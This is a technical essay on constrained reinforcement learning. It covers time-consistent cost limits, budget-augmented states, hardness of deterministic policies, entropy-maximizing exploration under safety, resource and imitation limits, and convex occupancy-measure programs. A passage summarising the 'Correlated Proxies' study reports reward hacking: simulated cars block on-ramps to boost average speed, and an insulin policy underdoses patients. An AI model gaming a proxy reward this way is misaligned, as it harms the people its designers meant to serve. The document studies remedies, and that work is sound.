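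Merging does work from $x$. With a multiplier of 200, both actions are worth zero at $y$, since $10-200\times0.05=0$ and $20-200\times0.1=0$, and any higher multiplier makes $a$ the better choice. But for an agent that starts at $y$, the limit isn't binding and the correct multiplier is zero. Chong and colleagues prove that the Bellman equation for the merged reward, with the multiplier set for the original start, still holds in every state the agent can reach. The policy may not be optimal from those states, though, because the original limit may no longer be appropriate.

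Their solution is to change the limit along the way. Let $d$ be the limit at the start, $\rho$ the probability of reaching $y$, and $u$ the expected share of bad time when the agent ends up elsewhere. The policy that is optimal from the start is then also optimal at $y$ under the residual limit

$$\frac{d-(1-\rho)\,u}{\rho}.$$

In Haviv's example, the residual limit is $(0.125-0.5\times0.2)/0.5=0.05$, which is 0.075 below the original limit. Chong and colleagues describe this difference as the part of the allowance that the agent has "spent" on the way to $y$. Only action $a$ satisfies the residual limit, so the plan is optimal at $y$ under that limit, but an agent starting at $y$ would face the original limit instead.

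### Should a limit depend on what can no longer happen?

Chong and colleagues doubt that this would satisfy Haviv. An agent at $y$ has not visited chain 1 and never will, yet the bad states in chain 1 rule out $b$. The objection amounts to requiring time consistency, a condition from the study of risk-averse planning. In Shapiro's version, which Chong and colleagues cite, a decision should not depend on scenarios the decision-maker already knows cannot happen.

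Residual limits can also become too loose to restrict anything. Chong and colleagues imagine someone who wants the expected share of time spent broke to be at most 0.3, and who has a tiny chance of winning a lottery. Suppose the chance is 1 in 100, and a loser who lives carefully is broke 0.2 of the time. The residual limit after a win is then $(0.3-0.99\times0.2)/0.01=10.2$. A share of time can't exceed 1, so this limit does not restrict a winner. If squandering the money is more enjoyable, the optimal plan is to squander it, because winning was so unlikely.

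Haviv proposes requiring every run to meet the limit, with probability one. A policy that is permitted at the start is then permitted in every state it can reach, and the agent must meet the limit even after good luck. But in his own example no policy is permitted, because half the runs end in chain 1 whatever the agent does, and the share there is 0.2, which violates the limit.

Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only the consequences of decisions. The designer would apply the 0.125 limit to chains 2 and 3 and leave out chain 1, which the agent at $y$ can't influence. Action $b$ is then optimal from both $x$ and $y$. Misra and colleagues also object to safety guarantees that shift with past outcomes. They give each state its own limit and multiplier and also arrive at $b$. Both solutions restore consistency by giving up the original limit of 0.125, because $b$ still produces an expected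 share of 0.15 from $x$.

The right answer depends on whom the limit protects. Suppose a company releases 1,000 such agents at $x$ and limits the total harm to the public. If every agent that reaches $y$ chooses $b$, the expected total is a fifth above the limit, even if each choice looks reasonable locally, so the agents should keep to $a$. If the limit is instead a promise to each agent's user, harm in other runs is no reason to restrict this one, and a limit on each run is more appropriate.

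### Putting the budget into the state

An agent that arrives at $y$ with an allowance of 0.05 is in a different position from one that arrives with 0.125. The usual repair is to record this difference by making the allowance part of the state. It's simplest when the limit applies to every run. If the agent has spent $u$ so far out of a total budget $B$, and $c(s,a)$ is the cost of an action, the best value at step $h$ satisfies

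$$V_h(s,u)=\max_{a:\;u+c(s,a)\le B}\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}\big(s',\,u+c(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

This is an ordinary Bellman equation in which the agent only considers actions that fit within its remaining budget. For example, if the robot may visit the field at most twice in a run, "at the base with two trips left" and "at the base with none left" are separate states, and in the second it can only wait. The rule also meets Shapiro's requirement, since the remaining budget depends only on what this run has actually used.

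When costs are discounted, *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) divides the remaining budget by the discount factor at each step, because a unit of cost tomorrow uses up less of today's budget than a unit of cost today. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that has a budget of 5 and spends 0.5 begins the next step with $(5-0.5)/0.9=5$, so it can keep spending 0.5 per step forever.

This repair makes the state space much larger. With three budget levels, the robot's two states become six. An agent with 1,000 states and three budgets of 100 levels each has a billion combinations. A neural network can take the remaining budget as an extra input instead of storing a table entry for each combination. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reviews several methods of this kind, including Sauté RL, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state and is designed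 to keep every run within it. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the agent's observations include its initial and remaining budgets as text, and the system subtracts what each turn uses.

Limits on expected cost are harder, because the running total of one run does not reveal what would have happened in the others. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, has the agent divide its budget in advance. In state $s$ with an expected budget $b$, the agent chooses an action and also a budget $b_{s'}$ for each possible next state, subject to

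$$c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,b_{s'}\le b.$$

Haviv's example fits this scheme if each chain's share of bad time counts as a cost when the agent enters the chain. At $x$ the agent has a budget of 0.125 to distribute. Chain 1 needs a budget of 0.2 and has a weight of one half, so it uses 0.1. The remaining 0.025 gives $y$, which has the other half of the weight, a budget of 0.05. The scheme makes the residual limit of Chong and colleagues part of the state, so an ordinary Bellman equation can use it. But the limit still depends on chain 1, so the scheme makes the computation consistent without answering Haviv's objection.

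Budgets do not remove the need for randomness either. In the left-right example with $\beta=0.75$, the surplus from starts on the right gives the agent an expected budget of 1/3 on the left, but crossing requires a budget of 1. An agent that randomizes therefore crosses a third of the time, while a deterministic agent cannot cross.

### The difficulty of avoiding randomness

Designers may still have good reasons to want a deterministic policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of a website that chooses at random what each customer sees. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers could make these choices reproducible, but the choices would still be hard to explain or account for.

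Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder to solve. When policies can be random and the limits are on expected sums, linear programming over the occupancy measure finds the optimum efficiently. McMahan notes that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with a single limit. With two limits, even finding a deterministic policy that satisfies both is NP-hard.

The essay proves the hardness of finding a permitted policy with a reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem. That problem asks whether a network of one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once, and it is a classic example of a problem with no known efficient solution. The towns become states and the roads out of each town become its actions. The agent starts in a chosen town and earns 1 each time it leaves that town, with a discount factor of 1/2. A deterministic policy takes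 the same road out of a town every time, so it either returns to the start every $m$ steps or never returns. If it returns, its total is

$$1+\left(\tfrac12\right)^m+\left(\tfrac12\right)^{2m}+\dots=\frac{1}{1-(1/2)^m}.$$

A round trip through all four towns earns $16/15$, a loop through three earns $8/7$, a loop through two earns $4/3$, and a policy that never returns to the start earns 1. An upper and a lower limit can together require the total to be exactly $16/15$. A deterministic policy meets both limits only if it visits all four towns before returning, since repeating a town earlier would trap it in a loop that excludes the start. An efficient method for finding deterministic policies that satisfy such limits would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

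A random policy can satisfy the same limits without making the round trip. If the network has a three-town loop and a route that never returns, the agent can mix their occupancy measures with weights $7/15$ and $8/15$, which again gives a total of $16/15$. Such mixtures make the problem tractable for random policies. Without them, the computer must search among separate deterministic policies, whose number grows exponentially with the number of states.

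Allowing randomness doesn't remove the hardness for other kinds of limits. McMahan lists limits on the probability of exceeding a budget, limits that must hold in every run, and limits that must hold at every moment of a run. Adding the budget to the state doesn't remove the hardness either. In McMahan's scheme for expected costs, a single Bellman update already contains the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Each possible next state is an item, and giving it a larger budget brings more future reward but uses more of the current budget.

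### Approximate solutions

Efficient algorithms become possible if policies may exceed the budget slightly. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, when limits must hold at every moment, a small relaxation of the budget is enough to find policies with optimal reward efficiently. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an efficient approximation scheme for deterministic policies under a wider range of limits, but it handles only one limit at a time.

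McMahan's 2025 algorithm handles several limits at once, including limits of different types. It assigns budgets to the possible next states one at a time, tracking how much it has committed. It also rounds budgets and commitments up to multiples of a small unit, which merges many nearly identical cases. Rounding up could rule out good policies, so the algorithm relaxes the budget check slightly. For any chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, the resulting policy earns at least as much as the best permitted one and exceeds each limit by at most $\varepsilon$.

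For a fixed number of limits, the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem if the costs aren't too large. McMahan shows that this is essentially the best possible guarantee unless P = NP. If the number of limits grows with the size of the problem, even finding a policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of meeting them all can be NP-hard.

A polynomial running time is still far from practical here. With one limit, $S$ states and runs of $H$ steps, the bound on the running time grows as $H^7S^6/\varepsilon^3$. For 100 states and 100 steps, $H^7S^6$ alone is $10^{26}$. This is a worst-case bound and real problems may be easier, but each additional limit multiplies it by another $H^6S^4/\varepsilon^3$.

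The tolerance can also be a problem when the limit concerns safety. A designer can tighten the limit by $\varepsilon$ before running the algorithm, so that the final policy respects the original limit. The reward guarantee then refers to the best policy under the tighter limit, which may be much worse than the best policy under the original limit or may not exist. In Haviv's example, no policy satisfies a limit of 0.124.

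## How do safety, resource and imitation limits change what gets explored?

A limit rules out some occupancy measures in the polytope, and a maximum-entropy agent spreads its visits as evenly as the remaining ones allow. Safety, resource and imitation limits rule out different occupancy measures, so they can lead to different exploration even when they look equally strict.

### Safety limits ration danger

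As in a constrained MDP, a safety limit usually caps the expected value of a cost $c(s,a)$:

$$\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,\lambda(s,a)\le c_{\max}.$$

The costs are fixed, so the limit is linear in $\lambda$ and makes one flat cut through the polytope. The limit doesn't necessarily keep the agent away from danger. Suppose an agent can divide its time freely among 100 states, 10 of them hazardous, and may spend at most 1% of its time in the hazardous ones. Its entropy is highest when it spends 0.1% of its time in each hazardous state and 1.1% in each of the others. It still visits every hazardous state, about a tenth as often as it would without a limit, and it uses the full 1% because rare visits add the most entropy.

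To keep an agent out of a hazard almost entirely, the designer has to set costs that allow it very little time there. In a grid world with four holes, Wolf and colleagues assign a cost of 50 to each step in a hole and −0.001 to each step elsewhere, and require the expected cost to be at most zero. If $h$ is the share of time in holes, then $50h\le0.001(1-h)$, so the agent can spend at most about one step in 50,000 there. In a second version, a hole has a cost of only 2, which raises the limit 25-fold, to about one step in 2,000.

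Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, tested a cost limit on exploration in five simulated tasks, from a room with a hazard in the middle to a car among moving obstacles. Their method maximizes state entropy within the limit. For comparison, they ran MEPOL, which maximizes state entropy without a limit, and two versions of SAC-λ, which maximizes action entropy within the limit. One SAC-λ version also had a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. MEPOL explored widely but went through the hazards. Both SAC-λ versions learned to be safe but left much of the safe area unvisited, especially in the room. Only CEM combined wide coverage with safety in all five tasks.

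The difference also affected later learning, when Yang and Spaan used the policies to guide new agents that had to reach a goal or press a button. Agents with the MEPOL guide earned rewards quickly but were hardly safer than agents that learned from scratch. Agents with an overcautious SAC-λ guide stayed safe but earned less than those that learned from scratch. Agents with the CEM guide learned quickly and safely. Part of CEM's safety advantage over MEPOL may come from a mechanism that let a safe guide take over when the new agent began to act dangerously. Yang and Spaan switched this mechanism off for MEPOL because its guide was unsafe.

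### A battery does not discount

A resource limit concerns a total over a run of $T$ steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c_1+c_2+\dots+c_T\big]\le d.$$

Yang and Spaan give the example of an electric vehicle, where $d$ is the battery's capacity. The limit is still linear in an occupancy measure, but one that weights all $T$ steps equally. Many algorithms discount costs instead, which can give a badly wrong figure for the charge a vehicle uses.

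Suppose the battery holds $d = 100$ units, a run lasts $T = 1{,}000$ steps and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. Yang and Spaan convert the limit on total use into a discounted limit with the formula $d/(T(1-\gamma))$, which gives 10 here. This limit is accurate for a vehicle that uses 0.1 units at every step. But a vehicle that uses 1 unit per step for 50 steps and then parks has a discounted total of 39.5, so it breaks the limit with its battery half full. A vehicle that stands still for 230 steps and then uses 1 unit per step until the end has a discounted total of 9.9, so it meets the limit even though it needs 770 units.

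An agent under a discounted limit therefore has a reason to stay near home at first and save its long trips for the end, when the charge it uses barely counts toward the limit. CEM avoids most of this problem by setting the penalty for further cost from a comparison of the undiscounted total with the actual limit. It still uses discounted costs to update the policy, because they give less noisy estimates. Yang and Spaan justify this combination for runs much longer than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

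### Averages, runs and steps

The battery limit above still applies only to the average. If half the vehicles use 50 units and the other half need 150, the expected total is exactly 100, but the second half run out of charge. Designers can choose stricter limits. In the table, $C$ is the total cost of a run.

| What the limit covers | Condition |
|---|---|
| The average over runs | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$ |
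| Most runs | $\Pr(C>d)\le\epsilon$ |
| Every run | $\Pr(C\le d)=1$ |
| Every step | $\Pr\big(c(s_t,a_t)\le d_{\text{step}}\text{ for all }t\big)=1$ |

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups safety and resource limits together because both concern accumulated cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition that must hold in every run, which suits a battery. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) notes that other work stops the process once the budget is used up. Limits that apply at every step suit applications where even one mistake is unacceptable, and *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives planetary exploration and healthcare as examples.

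Individual runs of the base-field robot can exceed a limit that holds on average. Suppose the robot may spend at most 0.3 of its time in the field. That share is $q/(1+q)$, so the probability $q$ of going to the field can be at most $3/7$. With $q=3/7$, ten-step runs that start at the base average fewer than three steps in the field, but about 22% of them include four or five.

The main safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with high probability, that every policy the agent tries during learning keeps its *expected* cost within the limit. Here, "high probability" refers to the randomness of the learning process, not to the cost of any single run.

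A small enough limit on average cost can guarantee that most runs are completely safe. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets such a limit for runs with steps $0$ to $T$. An unsafe step has cost $1-\delta/(T+1)$, a safe step has cost $-\delta/(T+1)$, and the expected total may not exceed zero. If $N$ is the number of unsafe steps in a run, the undiscounted total is $N-\delta$, so the limit requires $\mathbb{E}[N]\le\delta$. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of them, so at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of runs must be entirely safe. The hole costs of Wolf and colleagues have the same form. Without discounting, at most 0.2% of 100-step runs could touch a hole.

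Discounting weakens the guarantee by an amount of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$, which a slightly stricter limit can offset. The larger drawback is that the limit is often stricter than necessary. Suppose the designer accepts one unsafe run in 100, and an agent enters an unsafe state in one run in 200 and stays there for ten steps. The agent meets the designer's requirement, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05, five times the limit.

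### Staying close to a reference policy

An imitation limit says how far the agent's visits may differ from those of a reference policy. Wolf and colleagues measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\lambda\,\|\,\lambda_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\ln\frac{\lambda(s,a)}{\lambda_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}\le R_{\max}.$$

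This is convex in $\lambda$, but it isn't an additive cost, because the charge for a visit depends on how often the agent already makes it. Splitting the logarithm separates the part that is additive from the part that isn't:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\lambda\,\|\,\lambda_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\big[-\ln\lambda_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big]-H(\lambda).$$

The first part is an ordinary expected cost, which is high for whatever the reference policy rarely does. The second part is the occupancy entropy that the agent is already maximizing. An imitation limit thus resembles a safety limit on unfamiliar behavior, except that spreading visits more evenly lowers the total.

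If the reference never takes some action in a state, taking that action makes the measured difference from the reference infinite, which exceeds any limit. A deterministic reference therefore leaves the agent no freedom. The designer can avoid this by giving the reference some randomness or measuring the difference in another way. In one of their grid-world tests, Wolf and colleagues used a reference that goes right along one edge and then down another, and they limited the Euclidean distance between the agent's visit shares and the reference's. With a limit of 0, the agent must copy the reference exactly. As they raised the limit to 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the agent left the path more often and reached a higher entropy.

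For the base-field robot, let the reference go with probability 0.1 and choose the two field actions equally often.

| $q$ | Wait | Go | Each field action | $H(\lambda)$ | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (reference) | 0.818 | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.663 | 0 |
| 3/7 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 1.297 | 0.430 |
| 0.586 (no limit) | 0.261 | 0.369 | 0.185 | 1.342 | 0.738 |

Entropy rises with $q$ until $q$ reaches 0.586. A cap of 0.3 on time in the field stops the robot at $q=3/7$, and so does an imitation budget of about 0.430. The two limits yield the same policy here, but only the imitation budget depends on the reference. Suppose the reference still goes to the field as often but picks the first field action nine times out of ten. The cap still lets the robot stay at $q=3/7$ and use both field actions equally, but its KL divergence rises to about 0.583, which exceeds the imitation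 budget. To meet that budget, the robot would have to go to the field less often, favour the first field action, or do some of each.

An imitation limit can also prevent excessive caution. A robot that always waits satisfies any cap on time in the field, but its KL divergence from the original reference is about 0.201. A limit of 0.1 on this divergence would require the robot to leave the base sometimes.

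### What a limit on actions alone misses

The KL divergence between two occupancy measures has a state part and an action part. If $d$ and $d_{\text{ref}}$ are the shares of time in each state, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\lambda\,\|\,\lambda_{\text{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,d_{\text{ref}})+\sum_s d(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s)\big).$$

For the robot with $q=3/7$, about 0.175 of the 0.430 total comes from states and 0.255 from actions. Many algorithms limit only the action part. If the limit of 0.430 applied to that part alone, the robot could raise $q$ to about 0.57 and spend 36% of its time in the field, compared with 30% when the limit covers both parts.

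The gap can be far larger when small choices have lasting effects. Suppose the field is so muddy that each attempt to leave it succeeds with probability 0.01. A reference that goes to the field with probability 0.001 spends 9% of its time there, while a robot that goes with probability 0.01 spends half its time there. At the base, both almost always wait, so the action part of the divergence is only 0.007, while the state part is 0.553, almost 80 times as large.

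Limits on actions are popular because they are easier to compute. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) starts from a limit on the distance between occupancy measures. Its algorithm instead compares the agent's action choices with the expert's in the demonstrated states. The agent therefore doesn't have to estimate its own state visits, but it gets no guidance in states the expert never reached, and it may drift into those through a series of small deviations.

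*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compared the two approaches as remedies for reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on a proxy reward but badly on its designers' real goal. In one of the paper's simulations, self-driving cars are rewarded for the average speed of traffic, although the real goal is to shorten commutes. The cars learn to block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic flowing freely but leaves drivers on the ramps stuck indefinitely. Average speed was a sensible proxy under normal driving, but it failed when the cars reached situations that normal driving almost never produces.

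Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy. They prefer the chi-squared divergence to KL,

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\lambda(s,a)^2}{\lambda_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}-1,$$

because it reacts more strongly to unfamiliar behaviour. If the agent visits a pair 1,000 times as often as the reference does, the logarithm in the KL formula is only 6.9, while the ratio in the chi-squared formula is 1,000. They also prove a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between the stand-in and the true reward under the reference policy, and let $\Delta$ be the gain over the reference, in standard deviations of the respective reward. Then

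$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ge\frac1r\Big(\Delta_{\text{stand-in}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The robot's move from $q=0.1$ to $3/7$ has a chi-squared divergence of about 1.18. If the stand-in reward has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward, it must therefore rise by more than 0.47 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any improvement in the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues show that penalties on action choices can't give a comparable guarantee in general.

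The experiments used five random seeds and a range of penalty strengths to train each kind of policy. The table gives the median true reward at the best penalty strength, and higher is better. "Occupancy" here covers states and actions together.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | Action KL | Occupancy KL | Occupancy $\chi^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
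| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Insulin dosing gives the clearest result. The stand-in reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin, so the policy learns to give slightly less at each dose. Each dose looks close to the reference, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. With the action penalty, the policy did no better than the reference. The chi-squared occupancy penalty closed about 86% of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward.

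The evidence is weaker in traffic, where the difference between the two KL penalties is about as large as the variation between seeds. A chi-squared penalty on states alone did worse there than either action penalty, so leaving out the actions can also be a mistake. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the best penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which designers normally can't do. But the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, so a bad guess does less harm.

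For a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same. The user chooses the prompt, so the model's answers don't change which states it encounters, and the state part of the penalty is zero. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

### When the reference discourages exploration

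An imitation limit is most restrictive when the reference policy was built for a narrow task. Wolf and colleagues tested this with PointMass, a simulated object that moves around a square. They trained a reference policy with soft actor-critic to bring the object to the centre. Then they used a penalty method to maximize occupancy entropy with KL budgets of 2, 20 and 200, and recorded where each policy moved the object from 30 starting positions.

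The reference spent most of its time near the centre. With larger budgets, the agent spent less time there and covered the square more evenly. The actions it chose from eight starting positions also departed further from the reference as the budget grew.

These budgets are far larger than the robot's 0.430. With a budget of 20, a typical place the agent visits can be $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million, times as likely under its policy as under the reference. The budgets are this large partly because the reference is so concentrated. If its visits follow a bell curve around the centre, the density ten standard deviations away is $e^{50}$ times lower than at the peak, so even occasional trips to the edge use up a large budget. A designer can therefore tell little from the budget alone about how different two policies will look, and would have to try several values. The published results are mainly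 maps of visits, which show the direction of the effect better than its size.

### Different behaviours within the same limit

Imitation limits can also help a designer obtain several good policies instead of one. Vlastelica, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints*, train a set of policies, which they call skills, from recorded data alone. The skills should differ from one another, but each should stay close to an expert. As a measure of difference they use the mutual information between states and skills, which is high if an observer can tell from the robot's state which skill it is using. The limit for each skill $z$ is

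$$\mathrm{KL}(d_z\,\|\,d_E)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $d_z$ and $d_E$ are the state occupancies of the skill and the expert. It leaves out actions because the demonstrations record only the expert's states. In practice, their algorithm first reconstructs an expert policy from the data and then limits the KL divergence over states and actions together, which is easier to estimate.

The method was tested on Solo12, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. Expert recordings made up 1/160 of the data, and more than half of the other recordings came from a random policy. As the budget $\varepsilon$ rose from 0 to 4, the skills grew further apart. The robot learned to walk at about the expert's speed while holding its body at different heights, and the policies also worked on the physical robot. In standard simulated tasks, larger budgets usually brought more diversity and lower returns. A two-legged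 walker gained a little diversity but lost a lot of return, perhaps because few ways of walking keep it upright. A four-legged "ant" had several skills that performed almost as well as the expert.

Diverse skills helped when conditions changed. In the expert data, the Solo12 robot got past a box 0.2 metres high by either climbing over it or walking around it. A single policy trained to imitate all this data tended to climb, and it got stuck in front of boxes of 0.3 metres or more. One of the diverse skills always went around the left side and reached the target reliably. Other skills were less robust, so someone still had to choose the right one.

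The same group improved the method in *Dual-Force* (Kolev, Vlastelica and Martius, 2025). The earlier version needs a neural network that guesses which skill is running, and this network is hard to train from recorded data. Dual-Force instead measures the distance $\ell$ between the average features of a skill and those of its nearest neighbour, and it maximizes

$$\tfrac12\,\ell^2-\tfrac15\,\frac{\ell^5}{\ell_0^3}$$

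for each skill. The derivative is $\ell-\ell^4/\ell_0^3$, so the best distance is $\ell_0$. Skills that are closer than this push each other apart, and skills that are further away pull each other together. The designer can thus choose how different the skills should be.

Dual-Force also keeps closer to the original limit on states. Kolev and colleagues replace the limit with an expression they can estimate from the data. By the chain rule for KL divergence, this expression equals the original state divergence plus a term that measures how much the skill's choice of actions differs from the recorded data. This term can't be negative, so the new limit is stricter than the original, although they describe it as a relaxation. Apart from estimation errors, any skill that satisfies the new limit also satisfies the original.

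On Solo12, the expert walked with its body at a middle height, and Dual-Force found gaits with the body low, middle and high. In the obstacle task, Kolev and colleagues added fences 0.6 metres high that blocked the left side, the right side or both. Several skills did better than the imitation policy when one side was blocked and about as well when both were. They tested each skill in 30 simulated runs and reported only the skills that earned at least half the expert's return, so the results show that the method finds useful alternatives, but not that every skill within the limit is competent.

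### Does random behaviour make an agent less safe?

Random actions seem risky near a hazard, and Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*. They trained teams of simulated rovers to gather at points of interest without colliding. One version of their constrained algorithm had no entropy bonus, one rewarded action entropy, and a third, E2C, rewarded observations the agent had rarely made.

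With six rovers and a collision limit of 2, the version with action entropy performed worst. It failed to meet the limit, so the penalty for collisions kept rising and outweighed the task reward. The version without a bonus had slightly fewer collisions than E2C but did much worse at the task because it explored too little. With looser limits, the two baselines made some progress, but E2C still earned more reward. In tests with up to ten rovers, E2C earned about as much reward as agents without a safety limit, with about half as many collisions.

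The rover results don't completely isolate the effect of observation entropy. Aydeniz and colleagues multiplied the bonus by the value of the points of interest, so it also directed the rovers toward valuable points. Their other tests didn't use this weighting. In two of three games against an opponent, the agents without an observation bonus were much less reliable, and some learned to avoid collisions by standing still. All versions did about equally well in the third game.

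Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) find in *Viability of Future Actions* that maximizing action entropy can also make an agent safer. Suppose an agent in a grid can normally move in four directions, but a fence along a cliff blocks one of them. Its action entropy can reach $\ln4\approx1.386$ in the open but only $\ln3\approx1.099$ beside the cliff. An agent that maximizes total action entropy over time therefore prefers places where it has more safe options. As Massiani and colleagues raised the temperature (the weight on action entropy), the agent's most likely route moved away from the cliff and took longer to reach the goal.

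The same pattern appeared in a pendulum task. The agent earned more reward for leaning the pendulum towards 40 degrees, an angle from which it was too weak to recover, and it failed if the pendulum passed 90 degrees. At higher temperatures it kept the pendulum closer to upright and withstood stronger disturbances, although it had trained without any. A one-legged hopping robot also became more robust, but it hopped more slowly, and some training runs produced a robot that stood still.

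Two differences between the studies could explain their results. First, Massiani and colleagues tested their policies by taking the most likely action in each state, so randomness shaped the policy during training but was gone when they measured safety. Aydeniz and colleagues counted collisions while agents were still acting at random. Second, soft actor-critic, which Massiani and colleagues used for the pendulum and the hopper, rewards an agent for reaching states where it can act more randomly later. The algorithm behind E2C belongs to a family that normally rewards only the randomness of the current choice, which does not encourage an agent to seek out states with more safe options.

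High temperatures are dangerous if only a fixed penalty discourages failure. When a fatal action is otherwise as good as a safe one and carries a penalty $p$, an agent with temperature $\alpha$ chooses it $e^{-p/\alpha}$ times as often. With a penalty of 10, the agent chooses the fatal action about once for every 22,000 safe choices at a temperature of 1, but more than once for every three safe choices at a temperature of 10. The penalty therefore has to grow with the temperature. No finite penalty makes the random policy completely safe, but Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough one makes the policy's most likely actions safe.

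The preference for open ground may also explain why SAC-λ left so much of the safe area unvisited in Yang and Spaan's tests. Occupancy entropy creates no such safety margin, because a safe state at the edge of a cliff adds as much to it as an equally rare state in the open. The agent therefore has as much incentive to visit the edge, even if one slip would be fatal.

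## Can the problem be solved directly over visit frequencies?

Entropy and the usual constraints are simpler functions of a policy's visit frequencies than of the policy itself. A solver can therefore find the best permitted occupancy measure $\lambda$ first, then work out which policy produces it.

### From a linear program to a concave one

In a constrained MDP, every part of this problem is linear. With long-run averages it reads

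$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,\lambda(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,\lambda(s,a)\le c_{\max},$$

together with the flow equations and the condition that the shares add up to one. This is a linear program, which standard software solves in polynomial time. The classic reference is Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, rely on its theorems for the discounted case: the program is equivalent to the original problem over policies, and dividing each optimal share by its state's total gives an optimal policy.

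All the sums must use the same discount factor. Each discount factor has its own occupancy measure, so a designer who discounts fuel and collisions differently no longer has a single $\lambda$ to solve for. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a theorem by Feinberg (2000) that deciding whether the limits can be met is NP-hard in general when the discount factors differ.

Maximum-entropy exploration keeps the flow equations and replaces the linear objective with $H(\lambda)$. The limits may also be nonlinear, as long as they are convex. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022) calls this a convex CMDP. Its examples include an agent that imitates an expert as closely as a cost limit allows. Every local optimum of such a problem is also a global optimum, so general-purpose convex optimization software can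 handle it if the transition probabilities are known.

### The robot with a cap on field time

Suppose the base-field robot may spend at most 0.3 of its time in the field. If it earned a reward for field time, the linear program would set the field share to 0.3, and any split between the two field actions would be equally good. A solver that returns corners of the permitted region would give all 0.3 to one action. Adding an entropy term to the objective favours an equal split.

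As before, let $x$ be the share of time spent going, which equals the share in the field. Entropy rises with $x$ until $x=0.369$, so the best value the cap allows is $x=0.3$. Dividing this by the base's total share of 0.7 gives $q=3/7$. The entropy is then about 1.297, compared with 1.342 without the cap.

The multiplier $\eta$ is the slope of the entropy at the cap:

$$\eta=2\ln(1-2x)-\ln\frac{x^2}{2}\;\Big|_{x=0.3}=\ln\frac{32}{9}\approx1.27.$$

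It measures how much entropy the robot would gain per unit of extra allowance. Raising the cap from 0.30 to 0.31 should therefore add about 0.0127 to the entropy. The exact gain is 0.0118, which is smaller because each addition to field time raises the entropy by less than the one before.

| Cap on field time | Best $q$ | Entropy | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.708 | 4.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.250 | 1.089 | 2.89 |
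| 0.3 | 0.429 | 1.297 | 1.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.586 | 1.342 | 0 |

A cap of 0.4 has no effect, so its multiplier is zero. When a problem has several limits in comparable units, a designer can compare their multipliers to see which limit, if relaxed slightly, would increase exploration the most.

The right price also gives the right policy here, which it failed to do when the objective was linear. If the robot pays $\eta$ per step in the field instead of obeying a cap, it maximizes $H-\eta x$, and the only maximum is at

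$$x=\frac{1}{2+e^{\eta/2}/\sqrt2}.$$

A Lagrange multiplier of $\ln(32/9)$ gives exactly 0.3, and a slightly wrong multiplier of 1.20 gives 0.304. The multiplier works because entropy is strictly concave, so only one measure can attain the maximum.

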